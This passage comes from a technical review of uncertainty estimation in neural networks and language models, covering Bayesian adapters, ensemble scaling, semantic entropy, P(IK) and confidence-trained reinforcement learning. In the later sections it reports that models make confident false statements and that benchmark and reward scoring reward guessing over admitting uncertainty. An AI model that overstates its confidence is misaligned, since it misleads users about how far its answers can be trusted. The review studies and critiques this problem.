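The data support all three models equally, so the differences in spread don't reflect differences in knowledge. Training with dropout would have favoured equal weights, because they reduce the average error over the masks. Weight decay would favour them too, but in a deep network it doesn't control the spread in this way.

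A more defensible option is to use dropout during fine-tuning and keep it on for prediction. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) included this as a baseline in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, with a dropout rate of 0.1 and ten passes per prediction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) report in *BLoB* that early studies found this method improved uncertainty estimates only marginally, which agrees with the results below.

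### Bayesian adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Yang and colleagues trained about 6 million adapter weights for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Bayesian adapters put a distribution over only these weights, much as a Bayesian last layer puts one over only the final layer's weights.

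Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the Laplace approximation to an adapter trained in the ordinary way. The full matrix of curvatures would have 6 million rows and columns, so they approximate it separately for each layer. At prediction time, they treat the model as linear in the adapter weights. A Gaussian over the weights then gives a Gaussian over the logits, with covariance

Λ = J Σ Jᵀ

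where Σ is the covariance of the adapter weights and J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to those weights. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains, one then samples logits from this Gaussian and averages the resulting softmax probabilities. J has one row per possible output, which is manageable for four answer letters but not for the tens of thousands of tokens in a full vocabulary.

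Wang and colleagues instead learn the uncertainty during fine-tuning. Their method, BLoB, applies Bayes by Backprop to A and keeps a single value for each entry of B. B is treated differently because it starts at zero, so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model, and noise in both matrices would make the early outputs fluctuate too much. Several entries of the full weight matrix W depend on the same entry of A, so their uncertainties are correlated. For example, if B multiplies one uncertain entry of A by 1 and by 2, the two resulting weights always move together.

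Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB), proposed by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, starts from any finished adapter:

1. Rewrite B and A, without changing their product, so that the columns of B are perpendicular and have lengths d₁, d₂ and so on.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ to row i of A. Multiplying by B cancels dᵢ, so every direction the adapter can change gets the same amount of noise.
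3. Search for the largest σ that changes the loss on a set of examples by no more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.3%.
4. Average the predictions of ten noisy adapters.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this matches variational inference with some weight on the KL term. It matches ordinary variational inference only if that weight is one over the number of training examples, which a fixed tolerance doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model has one uncertain weight, an average loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 1. Noise with variance σ² raises the average loss by about σ²/2, so a tolerance of 0.3% gives σ = 0.055 however many examples there are. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. The tolerance therefore sets the scale of the uncertainty, much as λ does in evidential networks. Shi and colleagues note that adjusting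 the tolerance to suit the adapter and the data can improve results.

### Calibration gains and costs

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The table gives the expected calibration error in percent, where lower is better. The first four columns are reasoning benchmarks, each with its own adapter. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on college chemistry.

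| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande-medium | OpenBookQA | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 16.4 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 32.5 |
| MC dropout | 13.7 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 30.9 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 13.5 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 8.2 | 18.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 9.3 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| BLoB | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary adapter with TFB | 11.6 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 14.6 |

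On the four familiar benchmarks, BLoB cut the error by 61 to 70%, TFB by 26 to 29%, and MC dropout by at most 16%. Some of BLoB's gain comes from better training rather than averaging over uncertain weights. On ARC-Challenge, using only the mean of each weight's distribution lowered the error from 16.4% to 12.4%.

Laplace-LoRA's results are less consistent than they appear from its calibration errors alone. On ARC-Easy, its log loss was 1.04, against 0.46 for the ordinary adapter and 0.23 for BLoB, so its probabilities were worse overall. The comparison comes from the group that developed both BLoB and TFB. On chemistry questions, even the best methods had a calibration error of about 15%, so they remained unreliable outside the fine-tuning data.

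The extra training takes little computation. BLoB took 8 to 21% longer than ordinary fine-tuning and used at most 11% more memory. TFB needed 7 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor when it handled 12 examples at a time. Prediction adds more computation. *BaLoRA* (2026) points out that an ordinary adapter can be added to W₀ once and then requires no extra computation. BLoB and TFB average ten samples, each of which needs its own pass through the model.

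### What adapters leave out

The adapter in the Llama 2 example contains less than 0.1% of the model's weights, and every sample shares the other 7 billion. If pretraining taught the model the wrong year for a battle and the fine-tuning data never mention the battle, noise in the adapter might change the model's answer. The amount of change would reflect how sensitive the answer is to that noise, not how many pretraining documents gave that year.

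Bayesian adapters therefore describe uncertainty about what the model should learn from the fine-tuning data, given everything it learned before. Yang and colleagues chose this problem because, they argue, fine-tuned models have less data and worse calibration, whereas large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated. But a user who asks a general question usually wants to know the uncertainty left by pretraining, which these adapters don't capture. Sommer and Rügamer's suggestion to sample only a small part of a very large model has the same limitation.

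### Estimating uncertainty from small models

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use draft models, small models that some systems already run to speed up a large one. The draft proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. If several drafts assign probabilities q₁, …, q_K to the next token, their average is q̄, and p is the large model's prediction averaged over its posterior, the estimate is

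(average of KL(qₖ ‖ p)) = (average of KL(qₖ ‖ q̄)) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

The first term on the right measures disagreement among the drafts, and the second measures how far their average is from the large model. To make the drafts disagree usefully, Park and colleagues train them on separate parts of the data. Since p is unavailable, they also train a small model to imitate the average prediction of randomly perturbed copies of the large model.

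The formula is exact, but treating its result as the large model's epistemic uncertainty assumes that the drafts behave like samples from that model's posterior. Suppose two drafts both give a token a probability of 0.5 because they are too small to have learned a fact, while every plausible version of the large model gives it 0.99. The large model's epistemic uncertainty is then zero, but the estimate is 1.61, all of it from the second term. If the small model that replaces p hasn't learned the fact either, its own error may mask this gap.

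The method reduced estimation error by up to 37% compared with the baselines on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The drafts had 3 billion weights and the large model had 8 billion. However, the reference values came from copies of the large model with random low-rank noise added to their weights. Park and colleagues treat these copies as posterior samples, but the noise did not depend on the training data. The result shows that small models can predict the effects of such noise, but not that they can predict what the large model hasn't learned. The method was also competitive with one that perturbs the large model itself on a more practical test, detecting false answers, and it added little computation at prediction time.

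### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Even an exact posterior over a model's weights would not capture everything the model doesn't know. If no setting of the weights can represent the true distribution of the next token, all the plausible settings may agree on a wrong prediction. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) call this part of epistemic uncertainty "invisible" and the part that appears as disagreement "visible".

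They define both parts in terms of the log loss. Let E be the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect predictor because the next token is partly random. Then

average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first term on the right is the visible part, which they call the spread, and the second is the invisible part. Suppose the average member loss is 0.70, the ensemble's loss is 0.66 and E is 0.50. Then the visible part is 0.04 and the invisible part is 0.16, so the ensemble shows 20% of the epistemic uncertainty.

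Their main measure combines the members by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and two members give the first token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The combined probability is 0.75. If that token appears, the members' average loss is 0.40 and the combined loss is 0.29. If the other token appears, the losses are 1.50 and 1.39. The difference is 0.11 either way, so this kind of spread can be computed without knowing which token comes next.

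Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in 72 comparisons of public models and in 35 settings of small character-level models that they trained themselves. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi models came from training runs that differed only in their random seed. For Qwen, they paired models of similar size from two generations, whose training differed in more than the seed. They tested the public models on web text from August 2026 so that few passages would have appeared in the training data.

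Both parts of the uncertainty fell roughly as a power of model size, but the visible part fell more slowly. The table uses the fitted exponents to show how much each part falls when a model is made ten times larger.

| Models | Exponent, visible | Exponent, invisible | Fall in visible part | Fall in invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, C4 data | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
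| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

The paper gives Pythia's visible exponent as 0.138 in one place and 0.200 in another, but both are below the invisible exponent of 0.285. The share of uncertainty that an ensemble reveals therefore grows with model size. With the Qwen exponents, a share of 20% would become about 26% in models ten times larger.

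The size of this share is uncertain because nobody knows the irreducible loss of text. The researchers tried values from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and with some of these values the share grew only slightly. The measured spread doesn't depend on which value is used.

In the character-level models, the spread between training runs changed little with more training data after an early phase. Unlike the width of a posterior, this spread therefore does not directly measure how much evidence the models were trained on.

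### Larger ensembles or larger models

If the invisible part keeps falling faster than the spread, an ensemble should eventually have a lower loss than a single larger model trained with the same total computation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most ensembles still did worse than the larger model on ordinary text, though the gap generally narrowed with size. Some ensembles did better than the larger model on specialised material such as chess games and mathematical proofs. An attempt to force members to disagree increased the spread but made each member worse, which largely cancelled the gain.

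Sharing part of the training run saves computation but removes much of the disagreement. If several models share a fraction s of their training and then continue separately, the fraction of the spread lost is approximately

0.857 × s^0.445

Models that share the first half of training lose about 63% of the spread between independent runs, and models that share only the first eighth lose about 34%. Adapters lose even more. The researchers trained pairs of adapters from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through the run. By the formula, branches that retrained all the weights from there would keep about 30% of the spread, but the adapters kept only a quarter to a half of that, or roughly 8 to 15%. An adapter ensemble can still improve calibration on a fine-tuning task, but it misses most of the disagreement between independent pretraining runs.

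### Does disagreement collapse as models grow?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement can shrink as models become more complex. The clearest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If the probability that a network gives to a class has a variance of 0.04 across training runs, averages over eight networks have a variance of only 0.005, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before.

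Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into sub-ensembles. As the sub-ensembles grew larger, the measured epistemic uncertainty on images of house numbers fell, and those images gradually became harder to detect as unfamiliar. He suggests that a wide network may average over many internal components in a similar way. In small networks trained on MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as width increased, although accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten different subnetworks from one wide network, and their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. These results fit his explanation but don't establish it, and none of his experiments used language models.

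Kirsch's results don't conflict with those of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, because both found that disagreement falls as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that the remaining error falls faster, so disagreement can shrink while making up a larger share of the total. "Collapse" exaggerates the decline they measured in language models, because with the public-model exponents in the table, halving the spread would take a model between 32 and about 350 times larger.

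If disagreement is used as a warning, a threshold chosen for a small model would trigger too rarely in a large one, even if the ranking of inputs stayed useful. Gillis and Trappenberg list as an open question whether this loss of disagreement can be counteracted without the resources that full ensembles require.

### Tokens and facts

All these measures concern the next token, whereas a user usually wants to know whether a statement is true. Suppose a model always says that Paris is the capital of France but is equally likely to begin its answer with "Paris", "The" or "It". The uncertainty about the first token is 1.58 bits, even though the answer is always the same. The probability of a complete answer is also a poor measure of this, because it falls with length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59, and one of twenty tokens has a probability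 of 0.12.

Differences in wording can still count as epistemic uncertainty even when it is separated from aleatoric uncertainty. If one member of a two-model ensemble always begins its answer with "Paris" and the other always begins with "The", the standard decomposition assigns 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty to the first token, even though the models disagree only about wording. Johnson and colleagues address this for a single model by showing it an earlier answer, but their method requires training on pairs of answers.

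The opposite error, low uncertainty about a false statement, is more serious. A language model learns to predict what people write, so if 80% of the relevant texts repeat a myth, the best prediction gives the myth 80% probability. With enough data, every member of an ensemble will assign that same probability. The epistemic uncertainty about the text is then close to zero, and the 80% is a calibrated forecast of what the next document will say, but the myth is still false.

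The adapter tests mostly avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. Yang and colleagues, for example, compared only the logits for "True" and "False" or for the letters A to D, so each answer had one form, and the fine-tuning labels defined which was correct. Their calibration gains may therefore not carry over to free text, where a method has to detect when different sentences make the same claim, as semantic entropy is designed to do.

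## What would a network need in order to report what it does not know?

To report what it doesn't know, a network needs a quantity that tracks its ignorance, and that quantity has to affect what the network reports. Calibrated predictions don't guarantee either condition. Most of the relevant experiments use language models, and many train the model directly to report its uncertainty instead of placing distributions over its weights.

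### Prediction, ignorance and report

Suppose a model answers 63 of 100 questions correctly and attaches a confidence of 63% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 37 wrong answers. A second model also gets 63 right, and it attaches 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 36% to the other 50, of which 18 are right. Both models have a calibration error of zero, but the second has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.23.

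Another common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, not on calibration. The first model scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the second scores 0.79.

A network can also contain a quantity that tracks its ignorance without that quantity affecting what it reports. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model that gave each of the 365 dates the same probability would represent complete ignorance correctly, but if it answered by drawing from that distribution, it would state a single date without qualification and be wrong 364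 times out of 365.

### Five requirements

The table lists five requirements for an internal quantity that could support honest reports of uncertainty. The list is a synthesis, not an established standard, and the last column shows where each requirement comes from.

| Requirement | Test | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| It falls as relevant data accumulate | Vary how much independent evidence the model has about a fact | Literature: part of the definition of epistemic uncertainty |
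| It rises for unfamiliar inputs | Move to new subjects and tasks, and compare it with the errors there | Literature: a standard test |
| It separates ignorance from noise | Compare obscure facts with questions that have many acceptable answers | Literature: the epistemic–aleatoric distinction |
| The part that produces the answer can read it | Check whether the report carries the same information, and whether it changes when the quantity does | Synthesis, from work on hidden states and stated confidence |
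| It survives further training and changed conditions | Repeat the other tests after fine-tuning and with new kinds of question | Synthesis, from work on calibration after training and under shift |

### Learning from more evidence

An exact posterior automatically meets the requirement about data, but MC dropout with a fixed rate is not guaranteed to, as the lemma about duplicated data illustrates.

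In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early test of whether language models can report what they do not know, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion weights to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training set contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model, with one extra output, to predict these labels.

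The training questions came without source material, but P(IK) still changed when source material was added. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On mathematics problems, longer hints generally raised P(IK), hints with faulty reasoning raised it less than good ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

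These tests vary the evidence in the model's input. Varying the evidence in its training data is harder, but Kalai and colleagues identify facts that a model should not know. A model can't infer a fact that follows no pattern, such as a person's birthday, from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false statements after pretraining should be at least the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

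The bound is a special case of a more general one, which treats the model's probabilities as a test for telling valid statements from errors:

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here m is the fraction of statements that this test misclassifies when half are valid and half are false. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration. For a single unknown birthday, V is 1 and E is 364. A model that gives every date the same probability has m = 1/2 and δ = 0, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364 in 365, also about 99.7%.

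The bound applies to a base model, which is trained only to fit the distribution of text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a very poor model of text. Calibration to text can therefore force a model to make false statements, and avoiding them requires more than pretraining.

### Unfamiliar questions

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) transfers to new kinds of question. They trained one version on trivia only and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

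| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On story completion, the version trained on trivia had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would get. Its uncertainty rose on this unfamiliar task, as required, but it gave low scores to nearly every passage, including those the model could complete. Designs that measure distance from the training data, such as SNGP, face a similar problem, because an input can be unusual and still easy.

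Training on more tasks didn't make calibration reliable on new tasks either. On the school mathematics problems, the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, and the one trained on four tasks was overconfident.

### Ignorance and noise

P(IK) measures how often the model's sampled answers are right, which isn't always a measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, where the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so its target score would be 0.75 even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

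Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning. It takes three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σₖ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ), where p(Cₖ) is the share of answers in group k. *ShED-HD* (2025) gives this version, which needs no access to the model's probabilities.

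If every answer is a rewording of "Paris is the capital of France", there is one group and the entropy is zero. Three different birthdays give 1.58 bits, and ten give 3.32 bits.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to detect confabulations, which are false answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They call these only a subset of hallucinations. The method can miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The semantic entropy of those answers is at most 1 bit, and it would be zero if the model had made the same mistake every time.

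High semantic entropy is ambiguous too. Ten different answers give 3.32 bits whether the question asks for a composite number, where all ten are right, or for someone's birthday, where at most one can be. The measure only detects variation in the answers, so someone still has to know whether the question allows more than one.

The distinction is unavoidable in forecasting, because even a well-informed forecaster can be unsure of the outcome. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which turns a language model's forecast into a distribution over the probability of the event. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.20. As with the second-order losses discussed earlier, the outcome of a single event can't determine which distribution is better.

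Dai and colleagues use human forecasts to train a calibrator, a small language model with a billion weights. It reads a question and a larger model's forecast, then outputs a mixture of five Beta distributions, which allows for divided opinion. For questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, they train this distribution to match the spread of forecasts from different people. For Polymarket, where people trade on outcomes, they use the spread of market prices over time.

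They tested the calibrator on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every tested model's training cutoff. It reduced the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.027 and their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to correct all forecasts at once, achieved most of this gain without a second-order distribution, reaching 0.034 and 0.129. The average human forecast had a Brier score of 0.061, so the model's main weakness was its lack of information about the events, which calibration can't supply.

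The variance of the predicted distribution was still useful, because forecasts with higher variance had larger errors on average. The language models' stated confidence in their forecasts was a much noisier guide. But as Dai and colleagues point out, the calibrator has no access to the forecasting model's internal state. Its variance estimates how much people would disagree about a question and can't show whether the model recalled relevant facts or guessed.

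### From hidden states to stated confidence

A language model's hidden states, the values that its layers compute, may already contain a useful signal of its uncertainty. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict semantic entropy from these states. The probes worked across several models and tasks, even when they read the state at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. They predicted false answers better on new tasks, but worse on familiar ones, than probes trained directly on whether answers were right.

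The result means that a single forward pass contains some of the information that semantic entropy gets from many samples. It doesn't establish that the model uses this information when it writes an answer.

The signal might also reflect how hard the question is rather than what the model knows. A question about an obscure rodeo is hard for nearly every model, so a score could predict errors well from difficulty alone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of 12 billion weights with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and compared their P(IK) scores on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

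| Questions | Average P(IK) of model A | Average P(IK) of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B is right (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, but only by about 6 percentage points. If the scores fully reflected what each model could answer, they would be close to 1 for the model that was right and close to 0 for the other. In a second test, the researchers trained each model to predict which questions the other could answer. Model B was better than model A at predicting which questions B could answer, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two were equally good at predicting which ones A could answer. The scores therefore contain some information specific to the model, but they mostly reflect how hard a question is in general.

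Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the report itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, RLCR, also has the model write a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

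where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With the log loss in place of the squared error, a model that reports its confidence honestly has a negative expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65. It could get a reward of 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled rule avoids this problem if its penalty is bounded.

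A Qwen model with 7 billion weights was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both of these paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions to create real gaps in the evidence. The table compares several sources of confidence on HotpotQA and averaged over six other sets of questions.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
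|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reward, second model as classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

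With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence. Yet the probabilities of its answer tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72, so its outputs contained a usable signal that its stated confidence did not reflect. After training with RLCR, the stated confidence ranked answers almost as well as that signal and was far better calibrated, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1%.

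RLCR improves on the first model in this section, which always reports its average accuracy, by less than the calibration error suggests. At an accuracy of 62.1%, always reporting the average would give a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. RLCR also does not try to separate ignorance from noise, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge, so its confidence covers every reason an answer might be wrong.

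### Training that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because most tests reward it. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. Model A leaves the other 40 blank, while model B guesses and gets 8 of them right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, B scores 68 and A scores 60, even though B gave 32 wrong answers and A gave none. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

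According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), widely cited benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The paper adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can also reward confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward.

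Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, describes such a scoring rule in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The rule gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deducts points for an error. If the deduction is c points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a deduction of one point and 75% for three. With a deduction of one point, model B's score falls to 36 and model A's remains at 60.

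They explain why guessing survives training by arguing from incentives, but they don't measure how much of the problem benchmarks cause. The experiment by Damani and colleagues partly supports their explanation. After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right, and its calibration error on the other tasks rose from 0.40 to 0.46. But the base model was already badly overconfident, so the reward didn't create the problem.

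Further training doesn't always destroy the underlying signal. Kadavath and colleagues examined a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions seemed badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. The correction works only if the training has exaggerated confidence uniformly, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't correct.

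Models trained to report their confidence still do so less reliably on unfamiliar tasks. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question on those tasks, its confidences often added up to more than 1, so they couldn't all be right. When trained on mathematics, RLCR did no better on familiar problems than a separate classifier; both had a calibration error of 0.10.

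The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator generalized somewhat better to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market absent from its training data. For forecasts by a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, it reduced the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.059, whereas Platt scaling raised it to 0.148. The Beta-Bernoulli forecasts were fairly well calibrated but contained little information, since their Brier score was 0.228 and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

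### Confidence for single claims

A long answer can contain both true and false statements, so one confidence for the whole answer doesn't identify which parts to check. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split each answer into short claims and score each one separately:

confidence = α × (share of sampled answers that contain the claim) + (1 − α) × (score from a verification step)

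If a claim appears in eight of ten samples and the verification score is 0.6, then α = 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.7. A final step corrects the scores with temperature scaling or Platt scaling. The method can work with text outputs alone, so it also suits models whose internal values are not public.

On trivia questions, the scores for GPT-4o were better calibrated than temperature scaling of whole answers, with a calibration error of 0.006 versus 0.096. But they were worse than this simpler method at identifying which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.623 versus 0.765.

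On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the calibration error rose to 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to confident false claims, but their other figures suggest that the confidence was too low. As GPT-4o's least confident answers on TruthfulQA are discarded, the error rate among the remaining answers, averaged over all cut-offs, is 0.002. Since the confidence ranked answers worse than chance, an average that low implies that the researchers graded nearly every answer as right. The two results also use different signals, because α was 1 on the trivia questions and 0 on TruthfulQA. They show that good calibration on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another, but they don't show that misconceptions cause overconfidence.

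There is little evidence on newer models. The most recent model in the claim-level tests is DeepSeek-R1, and the newest Claude model in the forecasting study is Sonnet 4. Both are from 2025, and neither is a leading model in late 2026. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer hallucinations than earlier models, though they still occur. Fewer false statements don't necessarily mean better calibration, because a model can make fewer errors by knowing more and still be just as confident in the errors that remain.

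### Does the network have to be Bayesian?

The argument for a Bayesian design is that it defines what the network should report. A posterior specifies how fast uncertainty should fall as data are added, and it separates ignorance from noise within the chosen model. A confidence score learned from examples of right and wrong answers does neither. Such a score can also be trained only on questions with known answers, although users need it most for questions nobody has checked.

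The results with RLCR count against the claim that a Bayesian architecture is necessary. A network with a single value for each weight learned to report well-calibrated confidence on familiar questions. P(IK) also rose from 18% to 78% without a distribution over the weights, and networks trained on simulated datasets made accurate Bayesian predictions without one. In MC dropout or a Bayesian adapter, the uncertainty appears only as disagreement between passes, and a model writing an answer in one pass has no access to the others. Other software has to collect the disagreement and feed it back to the model, or training has to teach the model to predict it. Bayesian adapters also leave out the uncertainty that remains from pretraining.

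There is also evidence against the view that training the reports is enough. RLCR's error was seven times larger on unfamiliar tasks, and P(IK) differed by only 6 points between a model that could answer a question and one that couldn't. Both findings suggest that the reports rely heavily on which kinds of question are usually hard. With the ordinary reward, telling the model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while with RLCR the error was 0.09 even without that reasoning.

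A controlled experiment could test the two views against each other. Researchers could invent people, put each person's birthday in zero, one, ten or a hundred independent training documents, and train the network to report its confidence using only questions about other subjects. If its stated confidence in the birthdays then rose with the number of documents, a Bayesian architecture would look unnecessary for this purpose. If its confidence stayed the same for all the invented people, while separately trained networks disagreed less about birthdays that appeared in more documents, training the network to report its confidence would look insufficient.

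The two approaches can also be combined. Semantic entropy probes already learn to predict, from one pass, a quantity that otherwise requires many samples. An ensemble's disagreement could similarly serve as a training target for the confidence that a single model states. This target needs no answer key, so it could cover questions nobody has checked. But the model would also inherit the ensemble's misplaced confidence, including its confidence in any myth that all its members repeat.
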